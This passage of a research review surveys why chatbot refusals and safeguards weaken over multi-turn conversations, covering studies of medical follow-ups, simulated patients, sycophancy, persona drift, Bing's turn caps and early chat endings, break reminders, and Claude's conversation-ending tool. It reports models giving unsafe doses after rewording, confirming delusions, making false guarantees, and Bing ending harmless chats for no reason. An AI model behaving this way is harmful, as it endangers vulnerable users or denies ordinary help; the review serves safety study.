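Most refusals that failed did so at the first follow-up, after one rewording (1,565 of 1,789). The failure rate was 54% at turn 2 but only 12% at turn 3 among conversations that were still safe after two turns (131 of 1,092). Part of this drop is due to selection, since the weakest models and the hardest cases had already failed. Still, refusals that weakened gradually with each turn would not produce this pattern.

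Follow-ups that moved the question away from the user, towards other people or general knowledge, drew unsafe replies in 63% to 80% of the conversations that had begun safely, compared with 22% to 40% for follow-ups that asked more directly about doses, substitutes or buying. A direct follow-up resembles the question the chatbot has just refused, while an indirect one looks like an ordinary question that a chatbot should answer, and only the plan the user declared at turn 1 makes it dangerous.

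In 495 conversations, a model gave an unsafe reply at turn 2 and a safe one at turn 3. But if a chatbot names an antibiotic and a dose at turn 2, the user can still act on that information after a refusal at turn 3. A late warning helps only if it changes the user's mind, which the experiment couldn't measure. A test that graded only the last reply would have missed about a quarter (742) of the 2,864 conversations that contained an unsafe reply.

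The labels are fairly trustworthy. The two physicians independently labelled 400 of the conversations without knowing which model had written them, and agreed on 92.2% of replies. GPT-4o matched their final verdicts on 94.3%. It was slightly lenient, labelling 54.7% of the conversations that started safely in that sample as later failing, compared with the physicians' 60.1%. So the true figure for all 4,000 conversations is probably a little above 61.4%.

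It is less clear how the results apply outside the experiment. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that an app may add, and changing the settings shifted some models' percentages, especially Grok 4.3's. Small differences in the table shouldn't be given much weight, although every model was unsafe more often at turn 2 than at turn 1. The experiment also lacks a comparison in which the user declares the plan and asks the indirect question in the first message, so we can't tell whether the refusals weakened or the models would have answered that wording at turn 1 too.

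### Comfort that becomes a promise

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, studied conversations in which the user may never ask for anything forbidden. They created 50 simulated patients with conditions such as panic disorder, addiction and paranoia. Each patient talked to three models, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3, for up to 20 turns.

The conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary. It could do so by guaranteeing that nothing bad would happen, taking on the role of a doctor or case manager, presenting itself as the patient's main support, confirming a harmful belief, condoning self-harm, or giving direct medical advice.

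The researchers applied pressure in two ways. Under scripted pressure, the patient followed a set plan, moving from everyday troubles to harder demands whatever the chatbot replied. Under adaptive pressure, a planner read each reply and chose the next message to exploit any sign that the chatbot was giving way.

| | Scripted pressure | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
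| Mean turn of the first breach | 9.21 | 4.64 |
| The same, counting unbreached conversations as 20 turns | 10.6 | 6.5 |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Cheng and colleagues average only the conversations that ended in a breach, which makes the boundaries look shorter-lived than they were.

Adaptive pressure led to breaches in about as many conversations as scripted pressure, but much sooner. If the chance of a breach had been about 10% at every turn, 88% of conversations would have had one within 20 turns, and the average first breach would have come at about turn 7. Breaches came later than that under scripted pressure and earlier under adaptive pressure, so what the patient said at each turn mattered as well as the number of turns. Turn 9 is therefore not a natural limit on how long a boundary lasts. In the researchers' sample plan, the first six turns only build rapport,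 and a frightened person might skip them.

The most common breach was a false guarantee, such as "You will definitely be fine". False guarantees made up 56.5% of breaches under scripted pressure and 48.5% under adaptive pressure. For someone with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, such reassurance eases anxiety for a while but makes uncertainty harder to bear, so the person seeks more of it.

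Refusal training does little to prevent false promises, because a patient who asks whether she will be all right has made no dangerous request and deserves a kind answer. If a woman who can't sleep asks whether the nights will get easier, the chatbot can truthfully say that they do for many people, but "Yours definitely will" would be a false promise. The chatbot has to limit what it promises while continuing to talk. Safe completion could teach this in principle, but only if the developer counted false promises as harmful when scoring safety.

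In one case, the simulated patient was a newly sober man who distrusted the health system and wanted the chatbot to be his private sponsor. Gemini-2.5-Flash told him that it could not send the first message or notice a missed check-in. Later in the same reply, it promised to hold him to account every night, strictly and in confidence, although those limits ruled this out.

The weakest part of the experiment is the judging. GPT-5.2 wrote the patients' profiles, including the definitions of a breach, and then played the patient, the planner and the judge. If it classifies warm language as a promise more often than a clinician would, the patient pushes for such language, the planner exploits it and the judge records it as a breach. These errors all raise the number of recorded breaches, so they don't cancel out. Cheng and colleagues checked the logs of 20 patients by hand but, unlike Jamil and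 Schmitt, don't report how often clinicians would have agreed with the judge. The experiment also counts a slightly overconfident reassurance as one breach, the same as encouragement of self-harm.

The rates of 87% and 88% are therefore hard to interpret. The difference in timing is more reliable, because GPT-5.2 judged both kinds of conversation by the same criteria. But the planner and the judge were the same agent, so the planner had a better idea of what would count as a breach than any real patient would.

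### Whether length alone is to blame

Neither experiment included a user who chatted for as many turns without pressuring the chatbot, so neither can separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) has the same limitation. It tested persistent pursuit of one harmful aim over long conversations and found that safe first replies often didn't last, but it explicitly does not attribute this to length alone.

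A cleaner test puts the same messages to a model after different amounts of the same conversation. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) did this with an escalating delusional conversation. According to 404 Media, the models received none of the earlier conversation, 50 turns of it or all 116. More context tended to make the replies of GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro worse, but it made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervene more strongly. This is direct evidence that a longer history changes behaviour, though the direction depended on the model. A long delusional history contains more encouragement to play along and more evidence that the user is unwell.

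Losing track of what the user said earlier may explain some models' failures, but *DailySafe* (2026) offers evidence against it as a general explanation. The study took 60 everyday cases and edited one earlier user message so that a danger either remained or disappeared, for example by changing whether a driver's vehicle was too tall for a garage. The final request and the model's own earlier replies stayed the same. When newer models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had intervened in the dangerous version, they went ahead in the harmless version about 70% to 83% of the time, so the earlier message had clearly affected their decision.

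*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South. Users had often already told ChatGPT about an ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts. It used this information to personalise its tone and content but added no warnings or referrals. The finding comes from a riskier subset of conversations, and the study didn't test how replies changed when the history was altered, so it can't establish a cause. It does show that a model can use an earlier disclosure for one purpose and ignore it for another.

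### Training on short exchanges

Refusals may break down over several turns because models learn to refuse single requests and get little practice at maintaining a refusal. Changing the training can test this. *TurnWise* (2026) tested multi-turn training for general conversational ability, but didn't measure safety. The training raised a multi-turn score by up to 12.8 points with fine-tuning and 9.2 with preference training. *SaFeR-Steer* is more relevant because it varies the multi-turn part of safety training to find out what restores stable behaviour, but it uses models that handle images as well as text.

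The evidence from reminders is less direct. *SafeMT* (2025), another study of image-and-text models, found that harmful replies became more common as conversations grew from one turn to eight. Reminding the models of the safety policy during the dialogue helped. This suggests they had learned the policy but failed to apply it, as one would expect after training on short exchanges, though other causes could produce the same result.

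Interventions therefore support this explanation for some models and some abilities. Applying it to the eight models in TAF-MED is conjecture, because outsiders don't know what conversations their developers trained them on. Some companies may have trained on longer conversations than others, which could explain why Grok 4.3 kept most of its refusals and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept almost none, but nobody has tested this.

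### The opening words of a reply

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins. They compared Gemma and Llama-2 models before and after safety training. The trained models were very likely to open with a refusal, but if an attacker got them past the first few tokens, they often continued with harmful content.

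*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a reason. Fine-tuning teaches the model to start a refusal but teaches it little about what to do if the reply has started differently. The loss on each word of the example reply is −ln p, where p is the probability the model already gave that word. As an invented example, suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives "Sorry" a 5% chance as the first word of its answer to a dangerous request. The loss there is about 3.0, so training changes the model a lot. After "Sorry, I can't", the model may already give "help" a 95% chance because the preceding words make it likely. The loss is then about 0.05, and training changes almost nothing.

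Experiments show that the training method affects how far into a reply safety training reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents safety examples in a planned order. Compared with a standard method, this made the models' suppression of unsafe words between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strong. The models were also better at resisting attacks that skip the opening of the reply.

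It is much less clear that this weakness makes refusals fail from one turn to the next, because each turn begins a new reply in which the model can refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states and found the clearest signal of harm at the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Inserting that marker partway through a harmful reply brought the signal back, and the signal was clearer the longer the reply had run. These results suggest that the start of turn 2 should be a good time for the model to refuse.

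The explanation better fits a failure within a single reply. Jamil and Schmitt describe replies that warned of an emergency and then recommended a treatment anyway. A model trained mainly on how refusals begin could well write such a reply, though nobody has tested whether deeper training would prevent it.

### The model's own earlier replies

Before each reply, a chatbot normally reads the whole conversation, including what it wrote itself. A mistake at turn 3 becomes part of the material for turn 4. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality:

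p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

Here U is the user's messages so far and A is the model's earlier replies. On average, the model is less likely to be right when it sees both U and A than when it sees only U. The inequality concerns tasks that a user explains bit by bit, where an early misunderstanding can persist after the user corrects it.

Experiments that change the conversation history support this for accuracy. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the questions did not get harder, the models answered 10% to 14% of them correctly in the later turns with the full dialogue, and 82% to 86% with a verified summary instead. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found a milder effect in real conversations. Replacing the model's earlier replies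 with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its answers unchanged, and when the replies were kept, errors carried over from one turn to the next.

Safety may work differently. In the TAF-MED conversations that began well, the model had already refused, so consistency with its earlier reply would have led it to refuse again. Yet more than half of these conversations turned unsafe at the next turn. Removing the earlier replies might even reduce safety, since it would delete the refusal.

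Models gave an unsafe reply at turn 2 in 88.8% of cases where their first reply was unsafe, compared with 53.7% where it was safe. This could be because models stay consistent with their first reply, or because some models are weak and some cases difficult at every turn. Jamil and Schmitt suggest giving every model the same safe first reply, which would help separate these explanations.

Consistency more naturally explains gradual drift, where each comforting reply makes a slightly stronger one seem appropriate. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence so far in *Lost in Delusion*. They simulated 16-turn conversations between six models and users in growing distress. Each user had two versions, one with a delusional belief and one without. In the last four turns, both versions disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm someone.

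Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 handled both versions well, confirming the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. The four open models confirmed it in 41% to 61%. During the dangerous last turns, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed the user to help in 37.2% of its replies when the user was only distressed, but in just 8.3% when the same distress came with a delusion.

OLMo-3-7B had recognized the distress. When the researchers asked the models to rate it before replying, the models rated it moderate in 94% to 100% of the last turns without a delusion and in 88% to 99% of those with one. Better detection would not have solved the problem, because the models that failed had already recognized the distress.

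Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each time a model leaves a delusional premise unchallenged, it becomes harder for the model to object later, an effect they call "narrative debt". Longer runs of accepted premises were associated with fewer interventions in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44) and slightly more in conversations without a delusion (+0.26). The negative correlation fits their hypothesis, but a model that is bad at recognising delusions would also both accept the premises and fail to intervene, even if its earlier replies had no effect on it. A convincing test would be to rewrite those replies so that they questioned the belief, keep the user's messages the same, and see whether the model intervened more often.

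Instructing the model to assess the user's distress before replying made it less likely to enable harm in ordinary conversations, but not in those involving a delusion. Instructing it to look for a delusion and then plan its response made it confirm delusions less often. However, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that contained none. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction at any one turn, because the simulated user reacted to each reply and the conversations diverged.

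### Deference to the user

Chatbots also tend to agree with people. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this on 17 models with multiple-choice medical questions. They offered each model two answers, then introduced the others one at a time, asking whether it would switch.

On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the models averaged 57.4% accuracy when they saw all the answers together. When wrong answers arrived one by one, they chose the right answer and kept it to the end 41.0% of the time. In another version, the right answer was missing and the models had to keep choosing "none of the above", which is closer to maintaining a refusal. They did so to the end 25.0% of the time.

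Guo and colleagues conclude that models give up an abstention more easily than a correct answer, reporting falls of 32.4 and 16.4 points respectively. The 32.4-point fall is doubtful because they seem to have measured it from the wrong baseline. Their abstention table has the same starting figures as their correct-answer table for every model and question set. The final figure of 25.0% doesn't depend on that baseline, but it includes models that failed to abstain in the first place.

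In a more informative two-turn test, Guo and colleagues waited until a model had correctly chosen "none of the above", then suggested either the right answer, which wasn't among the options, or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer 93.1% of the time and the wrong one 4.2% of the time. Three of the Qwen 3 models accepted each about 48% of the time. That looks like deference, though a model that switched at random half the time would give the same result. Guo and colleagues suspect that preference training is responsible, since raters may reward agreement, but they didn't test this by varying the training.

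*SAFE-Teen* (2026) compared versions of the same simulated conversations in which only the teenager's responses differed. When the teenager pushed back, failures involving diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, with increases in more than 80% of the 18 chatbots. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave models context from two weeks of real use by 38 people. The models often became more agreeable, most of all when they received a stored profile of the user.

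*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models for warmth made them give more wrong answers, and that the effect was about twice as large when the user had stated a false belief.

These interventions show that pushback can cause failures and that training for warmth can increase agreement, but not that ordinary preference training caused the failures in the two main experiments. Deference is a plausible reason for the false guarantees, because the simulated patients asked for them. It explains the TAF-MED results less well, because those users only reworded the question and never argued with a refusal.

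### Drift from the assistant's usual character

Training also gives a chatbot the character of a helpful assistant, and long conversations can move it away from that. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Conversations with vulnerable users seem especially likely to cause this drift.

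*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested this cause directly. The researchers identified a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to the assistant's character. They then replayed several troubling conversations while preventing the activity from moving too far along that direction. The models gave fewer harmful replies like those in the original conversations, which had reinforced delusions, supported isolation and encouraged suicidal thoughts. Because the user's messages were identical, the difference must have come from the change inside the model.

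The evidence comes from individual case studies, and a real user would have answered the better replies differently. But some of the original conversations had gone wrong because of their subject alone, even though the user hadn't tried to push the model. The same failure could happen to someone like the sleepless woman, who isn't trying to get around anything for most of her conversation.

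## Limits set by turn count or by the clock

If a chatbot's replies get worse as a conversation grows, the developer can limit the conversation's length. Microsoft did this in February 2023, ten days after it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Software can count turns without interpreting their content, so this kind of limit still works when the model no longer follows the conversation or the user has persuaded it not to refuse a request.

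### Bing Chat's first weeks

Bing Chat combined web search with OpenAI's GPT-4. More than a million people tried the preview in its first two weeks, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft said most of them responded positively, but others received insults or declarations of love. In an exchange Fortune had reported the week before, Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and accused the user who corrected it of wasting its time. One of its recommendations was to "End this conversation, and start a new one with a better attitude." GeekWire reports that Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, found his conversation with Bing so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

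*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's review of the first week of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. It gave two likely causes: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A limit on session length directly addresses the first cause but does much less about the second, because a user can be hostile from the first message.

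### From five turns to thirty

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day. Another post titled *The new Bing & Edge* explained that after the fifth turn, Bing would prompt the user to start a new topic and the earlier context would be cleared. The user could then start another conversation immediately, unless they had reached the daily limit.

Microsoft chose a low cap partly because most testers found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. But these testers were using a search engine, and five turns is very few for someone who wants to talk about a death. Testers soon asked for longer chats. Within a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced slightly higher caps and said the company had imposed the original ones because of a "handful of cases". Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* and its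 later article on the 15-turn limit report the next two increases, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reports the last two.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Later in February | 6 | 60 |
| March | 10 | 120 |
| March | 15 | 150 |
| March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By June, Bing allowed conversations twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first reported trouble. Microsoft's announcements included no failure rates for longer chats, so it is unclear whether the model had improved enough or the company had accepted more risk to satisfy its users. A year after the launch, Microsoft (2024) still listed the turn limit as its remedy for "conversational drift".

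Two smaller changes made the limit less abrupt. While the cap was six, Microsoft added a turn counter and a traffic-light signal under each reply, so users could see how close they were to the limit. Ni and Yang recommend this kind of advance explanation for chatbots that may have to refuse a distressed user. In June, Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* announced that users could continue conversations that had reached the old limit.

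### Starting again with an empty history

Capping the length of each conversation reduces harm only if starting a new one makes the next reply safer. In a hypothetical case where 1% of replies are harmful at every turn, a user who takes 50 turns will receive an average of 0.5 harmful replies, whether in one chat or in ten chats of five turns each. The cap would then inconvenience the user without reducing harm.

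Now suppose that 0.1% of replies are harmful in the first five turns and 1% after that. The long chat produces 5 × 0.001 + 45 × 0.01 = 0.455 harmful replies on average. The ten short chats produce 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, about a ninth as many. The short chats do better only because the example assumes that risk rises within a conversation and falls again when the history disappears.

That assumption is reasonable for Bing if Microsoft was right that long sessions confused the model, but it doesn't hold for every chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly when given a longer history of delusional conversation, so clearing that history would remove the evidence that something was wrong.

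If chats were capped at eight turns, the sleepless woman's request at turn 9 for a dose to use in a story would open a new chat and look like a novelist's research. A developer could combine the cap with something like OpenAI's safety summaries, to keep the warning without the confusing material.

### Short harmful conversations and long helpful ones

Even when a fresh start helps, the developer has to choose how many turns to allow before it. Imagine two conversations with no turn limit. In the first, the chatbot starts confirming a frightened man's delusion at turn 3 and continues until he leaves after turn 20. In the second, the chatbot is still giving a widower good help at turn 40 with his wife's paperwork and his first months alone.

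| Cap | Harmful turns in the first conversation | Helpful turns lost from the second, up to turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 38 |
| 5 | 3 | 35 |
| 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 40 | 18 | 0 |

A cap at turn 10 is a missed stop in the first conversation because it comes eight harmful turns too late, though it still prevents the last ten. In the second conversation, the same cap is a false stop. No single cap can both prevent all the harm, which requires a limit below 3, and preserve all the help shown here, which requires a limit of at least 40.

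The balance also depends on how common each kind of conversation is. If there were a thousand conversations like the widower's for every one like the frightened man's, a two-turn cap would remove 38,000 helpful turns to prevent 18 harmful ones.

Under the stopping rule from the first section, a conversation that starts with a 0.15% probability of harm reaches the 5% threshold only if the evidence multiplies the odds of harm by about 35. If 10% of safe conversations go beyond turn 5, passing that turn multiplies the odds by at most 10, even if every harmful conversation also goes that far, so turn count alone can't reach the threshold.

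A much longer conversation could be stronger evidence of harm. If 1% of safe conversations reached 50 messages, as about 1% of all Bing conversations did, at least 35% of harmful ones would have to reach that length to multiply the odds of harm by 35. If only 10% did, the probability of harm would rise to about 1.5%, still far below the threshold. This illustration is rough because the starting probability comes from ChatGPT and the share of long conversations from Bing, but it shows why length alone is usually a weak sign of harm.

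The experiments on persistence suggest that many failures would happen before a conversation reached even a strict cap. All the unsafe replies that Jamil and Schmitt recorded came within three turns, so Bing's first limit would not have prevented any of them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the average first breach came well after turn 5 under scripted pressure but just before turn 5 under adaptive pressure. A five-turn cap would therefore work better against slow drift than against a user who quickly finds what works.

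The great advantage of a turn limit is that users can't argue their way past it. Calling a request fiction may persuade a model to answer, but it doesn't change the turn count. Users can get around a cap on one conversation by opening another, so Bing's daily cap mattered too. Neither cap stopped users from switching to a different chatbot.

### Bing's endings before the limit

Bing could also end a conversation before it reached the cap. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) attributes these endings to a classifier and written instructions. One instruction told the model to stop responding and end the conversation when it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Another told it to disengage gracefully if it detected adversarial behavior.

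The evidence about how this worked is incomplete. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) confirms that a set of instructions, called a metaprompt, guided the model, but its example is only about using the user's language. It also describes classifiers that flagged harmful content in users' messages and in replies. After a flag, the system could, for example, withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. The paper's examples don't include closing the chat, so the classifiers' role in ending chats is less certain than Ensign and colleagues suggest.

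The instruction about tension would be a dangerous rule for conversations about suicide. By turn 10 the sleepless woman is angry, and a model that followed the instruction would close the chat on her when she is already in danger. A rule based on tension treats her like someone who is insulting a search engine for fun. (Anthropic's later tool for letting Claude end conversations excludes users who may be at risk of harming themselves.)

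Bing often ended conversations that were not tense. In a Bloomberg report republished by The Edge Singapore, the author thanked Bing for being cheerful, then clicked on a question Bing had suggested, "How do you feel about being a search engine?" Bing replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation, which was a clear false stop. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that Microsoft banned discussion of Bing itself when it introduced the first turn caps, which may explain why the question ended the conversation.

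Users complained that Bing ended chats early. *Bing AI cannot convince me to keep using Bing in six responses*, a Microsoft forum post of 2 March by thiagojramos (2023), described conversations that stopped abruptly before reaching the six-reply limit. He compared the experience to a salesperson "slamming the door in my face". He also found that he could make Bing end a conversation by pasting its own closing message back to it. People whose chats ended normally had little reason to post, so we can't tell from such complaints how common the problem was.

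Microsoft acknowledged that Bing was ending some conversations unnecessarily. In April 2023, its *Bing Preview Release Notes* said that the company had reduced these endings, and *Bing Chat now with Travel and Recipe Grounding Improvements* announced further changes to "some of the most egregious scenarios". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, said that month that one improvement had cut the worst category, cases where Bing refused to continue for no obvious reason, to less than a third of its previous level (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023).

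That improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate. The same proportional fall could be from 9% of conversations to 3%, which would still be a serious nuisance, or from 0.9% to 0.3%, which would be a fairly rare one. Fewer endings also don't necessarily mean better decisions, because a developer can eliminate false stops by never ending a chat. Microsoft gave no corresponding figure in its announcements for harmful conversations that Bing failed to stop.

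### Reminders after a period of time

Later rules have mostly used the clock, and most of them interrupt the conversation without ending it. OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks if this is a good time for a break. It appears during "long sessions", but the announcement gives no number of minutes or turns, and OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the timing. The two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so the user decides whether to stop.

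Two American states require by law that companion chatbots, which are designed or able to sustain a human-like relationship with a user, give periodic reminders. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

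California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires reminders at least every three hours. They apply only to users the operator knows are minors, but they must suggest a break as well as disclose that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue. Neither law requires the operator to end the chat after three hours. Both separately require a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and its use depends on what the user writes.

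At one turn every two minutes, a user would reach turn 90 before the first periodic reminder appeared at three hours. The reminder could interrupt a teenager's long night of chatting, but it would come far too late for the failures that Jamil and Schmitt found at turn 2. It also would not appear in shorter conversations spread over months, like those described in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, chose a firmer limit. In October 2025 it announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce that allowance. This was company policy, separate from the duties in the two state laws. The final rule depended on age rather than time, so it would apply from a user's first message. This avoids having to choose a turn number, but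 it also blocks any open-ended conversations that would have helped these users.

A user can dismiss an unnecessary reminder with one click, so a developer can show reminders often. But a reminder prevents harm only if the user takes the break or thinks differently about the conversation afterwards. OpenAI's announcement gave no figures on how often either happens. Clicks on "This was helpful" wouldn't show this, since a user can press the button without intending to leave.

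A developer could test a reminder by showing it to a randomly chosen half of users and comparing how long each half stayed. Shorter sessions among those who saw it would show that it changed behaviour, but not that it reduced harm. The widower might see the reminder and go to bed, while the frightened man might press "Keep chatting". The test would also have to compare what happened in the conversations that continued.

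## Claude's ability to end a conversation, and experiments on models that leave

In August 2025, Anthropic began letting two of its models decide to end a chat in a small set of cases. Break reminders leave that decision to the user, while turn caps end a chat after a fixed number of turns. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced the feature for the company's consumer apps.

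### How the tool works

Anthropic gave the models a tool for closing a chat, a command they can issue during the conversation. Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, quote the description that Opus 4 received, which says that the tool closes the conversation and prevents any further messages.

The model may use the tool as a last resort, when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests, several attempts to redirect them have failed, and a productive exchange no longer seems possible. It may also use the tool when the user explicitly asks it to end the chat. According to Ensign and colleagues, the model must first give a clear warning, and a user who asked to end the chat must confirm that they understand this is permanent. A screenshot from Anthropic shows Claude asking for this confirmation.

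When Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but can start another immediately, and the other chats on the account are unaffected. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, so calling the ending "permanent" is a little misleading. Anthropic allows editing so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them. But a user who wants to keep harassing the model can return to the message before the warning and try again, and someone who asked Claude to end the chat because they couldn't stop chatting can undo the ending in seconds.

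Anthropic directs Claude not to end a conversation when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues summarise are broader, ruling this out in cases of potential self-harm, suicide, mental health crisis or violent harm, whether or not the danger is imminent. The broader wording seems better because Claude can mistake someone in crisis for an abusive user, or the reverse, and closing the chat on someone in crisis is much worse than staying with an abusive user and continuing to refuse.

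The sleepless woman from the first section could meet both conditions at once. By turn 10 she is angry and has asked for the same dangerous information three times, which looks like a persistent harmful request. The exception should keep the chat open, because at turn 7 she wrote that some nights she would be glad not to wake up. If she had written that in another chat the day before, Claude would have much less reason to apply the exception.

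### A limit designed around the model

Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end a conversation mainly as part of its work on AI welfare, which considers whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. The company says it is highly uncertain whether they do. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it tested the model's preferences and reported that the model strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Anthropic considers the feature an easy precaution in case the model's welfare matters. In a later document about the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic promises to try to give Claude "actions that make its situation easier".

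This reasoning affects where the threshold lies. The last-resort rule depends on how the user treats the model and what the user keeps asking for, not on how the conversation affects the user. At turn 6 the sleepless woman has heard more than she wanted about her brother's last days, but she has been polite throughout and is far from the threshold. A man whose delusion the chatbot keeps confirming may likewise stay friendly for a hundred turns. The user's tolerance counts only if the user asks to end the chat, and a user who can do that could usually close the window instead.

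Anthropic also deliberately set a high threshold for ending conversations. It expects the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, even when they discuss very controversial subjects. A reporter for The Decoder tried to make Claude end a conversation, but it kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

### Later models

It is unclear which later models have the tool. Anthropic's announcement names only Opus 4 and 4.1, and the company doesn't seem to have published a list since. It has released many models in that time, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

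Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each chat, aren't enough to establish whether a model has the tool for ending a conversation. The published prompt for Opus 4.1 doesn't mention the tool, though that model certainly had it. So the tool's absence from Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt for a much newer model, proves little. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison asked Opus 4.7 to list its tools, and the list it gave had 23, none of which ends a conversation. This is some evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked the tool, but models can describe their own tools wrongly.

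The published prompts have changed how Claude should treat rude users when it stays in a conversation. Willison (2025) quotes a line added to three models' prompts in November 2025 that allows Claude to "insist on kindness and dignity". Under the Opus 5 prompt of July 2026, Claude should not become more submissive when a user is abusive.

The Opus 5 prompt also tells Claude to respect a user's wish to leave and not try to draw out another message. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, found that the earlier Fable 5 prompt went further, telling Claude never to ask anyone to keep talking and to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. The Fable 5.1 prompt no longer includes those lines. Breunig guesses, without data, that they had either made conversations end too abruptly or reduced use of the product. The first guess is plausible, since someone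 in crisis might think a chatbot wants to stop if it doesn't offer to keep talking.

### A test of when Claude leaves

Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a simulated exit tool. The instructions paraphrased Anthropic's public rules. Scripted users sent five to eight messages regardless of how the model replied.

| Type of conversation | Chats the model ended |
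|---|---|
| User asks to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Persistent harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
| Endless, pointless messages | 2 of 8 |
| Ordinary frustration | 2 of 12 |
| Verbal abuse | 0 of 16 |
| "You exist to serve me" | 0 of 12 |
| Emotional dependency | 0 of 12 |
| Crisis | 0 of 8 |

The model followed the exception for people in crisis in all eight conversations, but eight is too few to show that it does so reliably. A model that closed one such chat in five would still close none of the eight about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The test was also fairly easy, because the users openly expressed distress and begged the model not to leave. A suicidal user who was insulting the model would have been a harder case.

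The two endings with frustrated users were false stops, since those users were rude but still working on a task. But the model never left over verbal abuse alone, although Anthropic names abuse as a reason for the feature. Mehta quotes Anthropic's welfare assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which found that in most cases that model would rather try to help abusive users than leave.

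In at least one of the conversations with persistent harmful requests, a user who claimed to be a medical student asked for the lethal doses of common painkillers, and the model provided them instead of refusing or leaving. The ability to leave doesn't help if the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful, and it may recognise the harm only after it has answered.

With the option to leave, the model's replies to verbal abuse became more appeasing, by 0.47 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.92). Mehta had expected the option to make the model firmer even when it stayed. The same Claude model also scored the replies, so people or an unrelated model need to confirm this small difference.

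### Three ways to offer an exit

Sonnet 4.6 had rules for leaving. Ensign and colleagues studied what models do when they have an exit but nobody tells them when it is appropriate. They offered it in three ways:

- Under the tool method, the model could call a tool if it "would prefer to switch to a new interaction".
- Under the string method, the model could write a particular word in capitals to leave.
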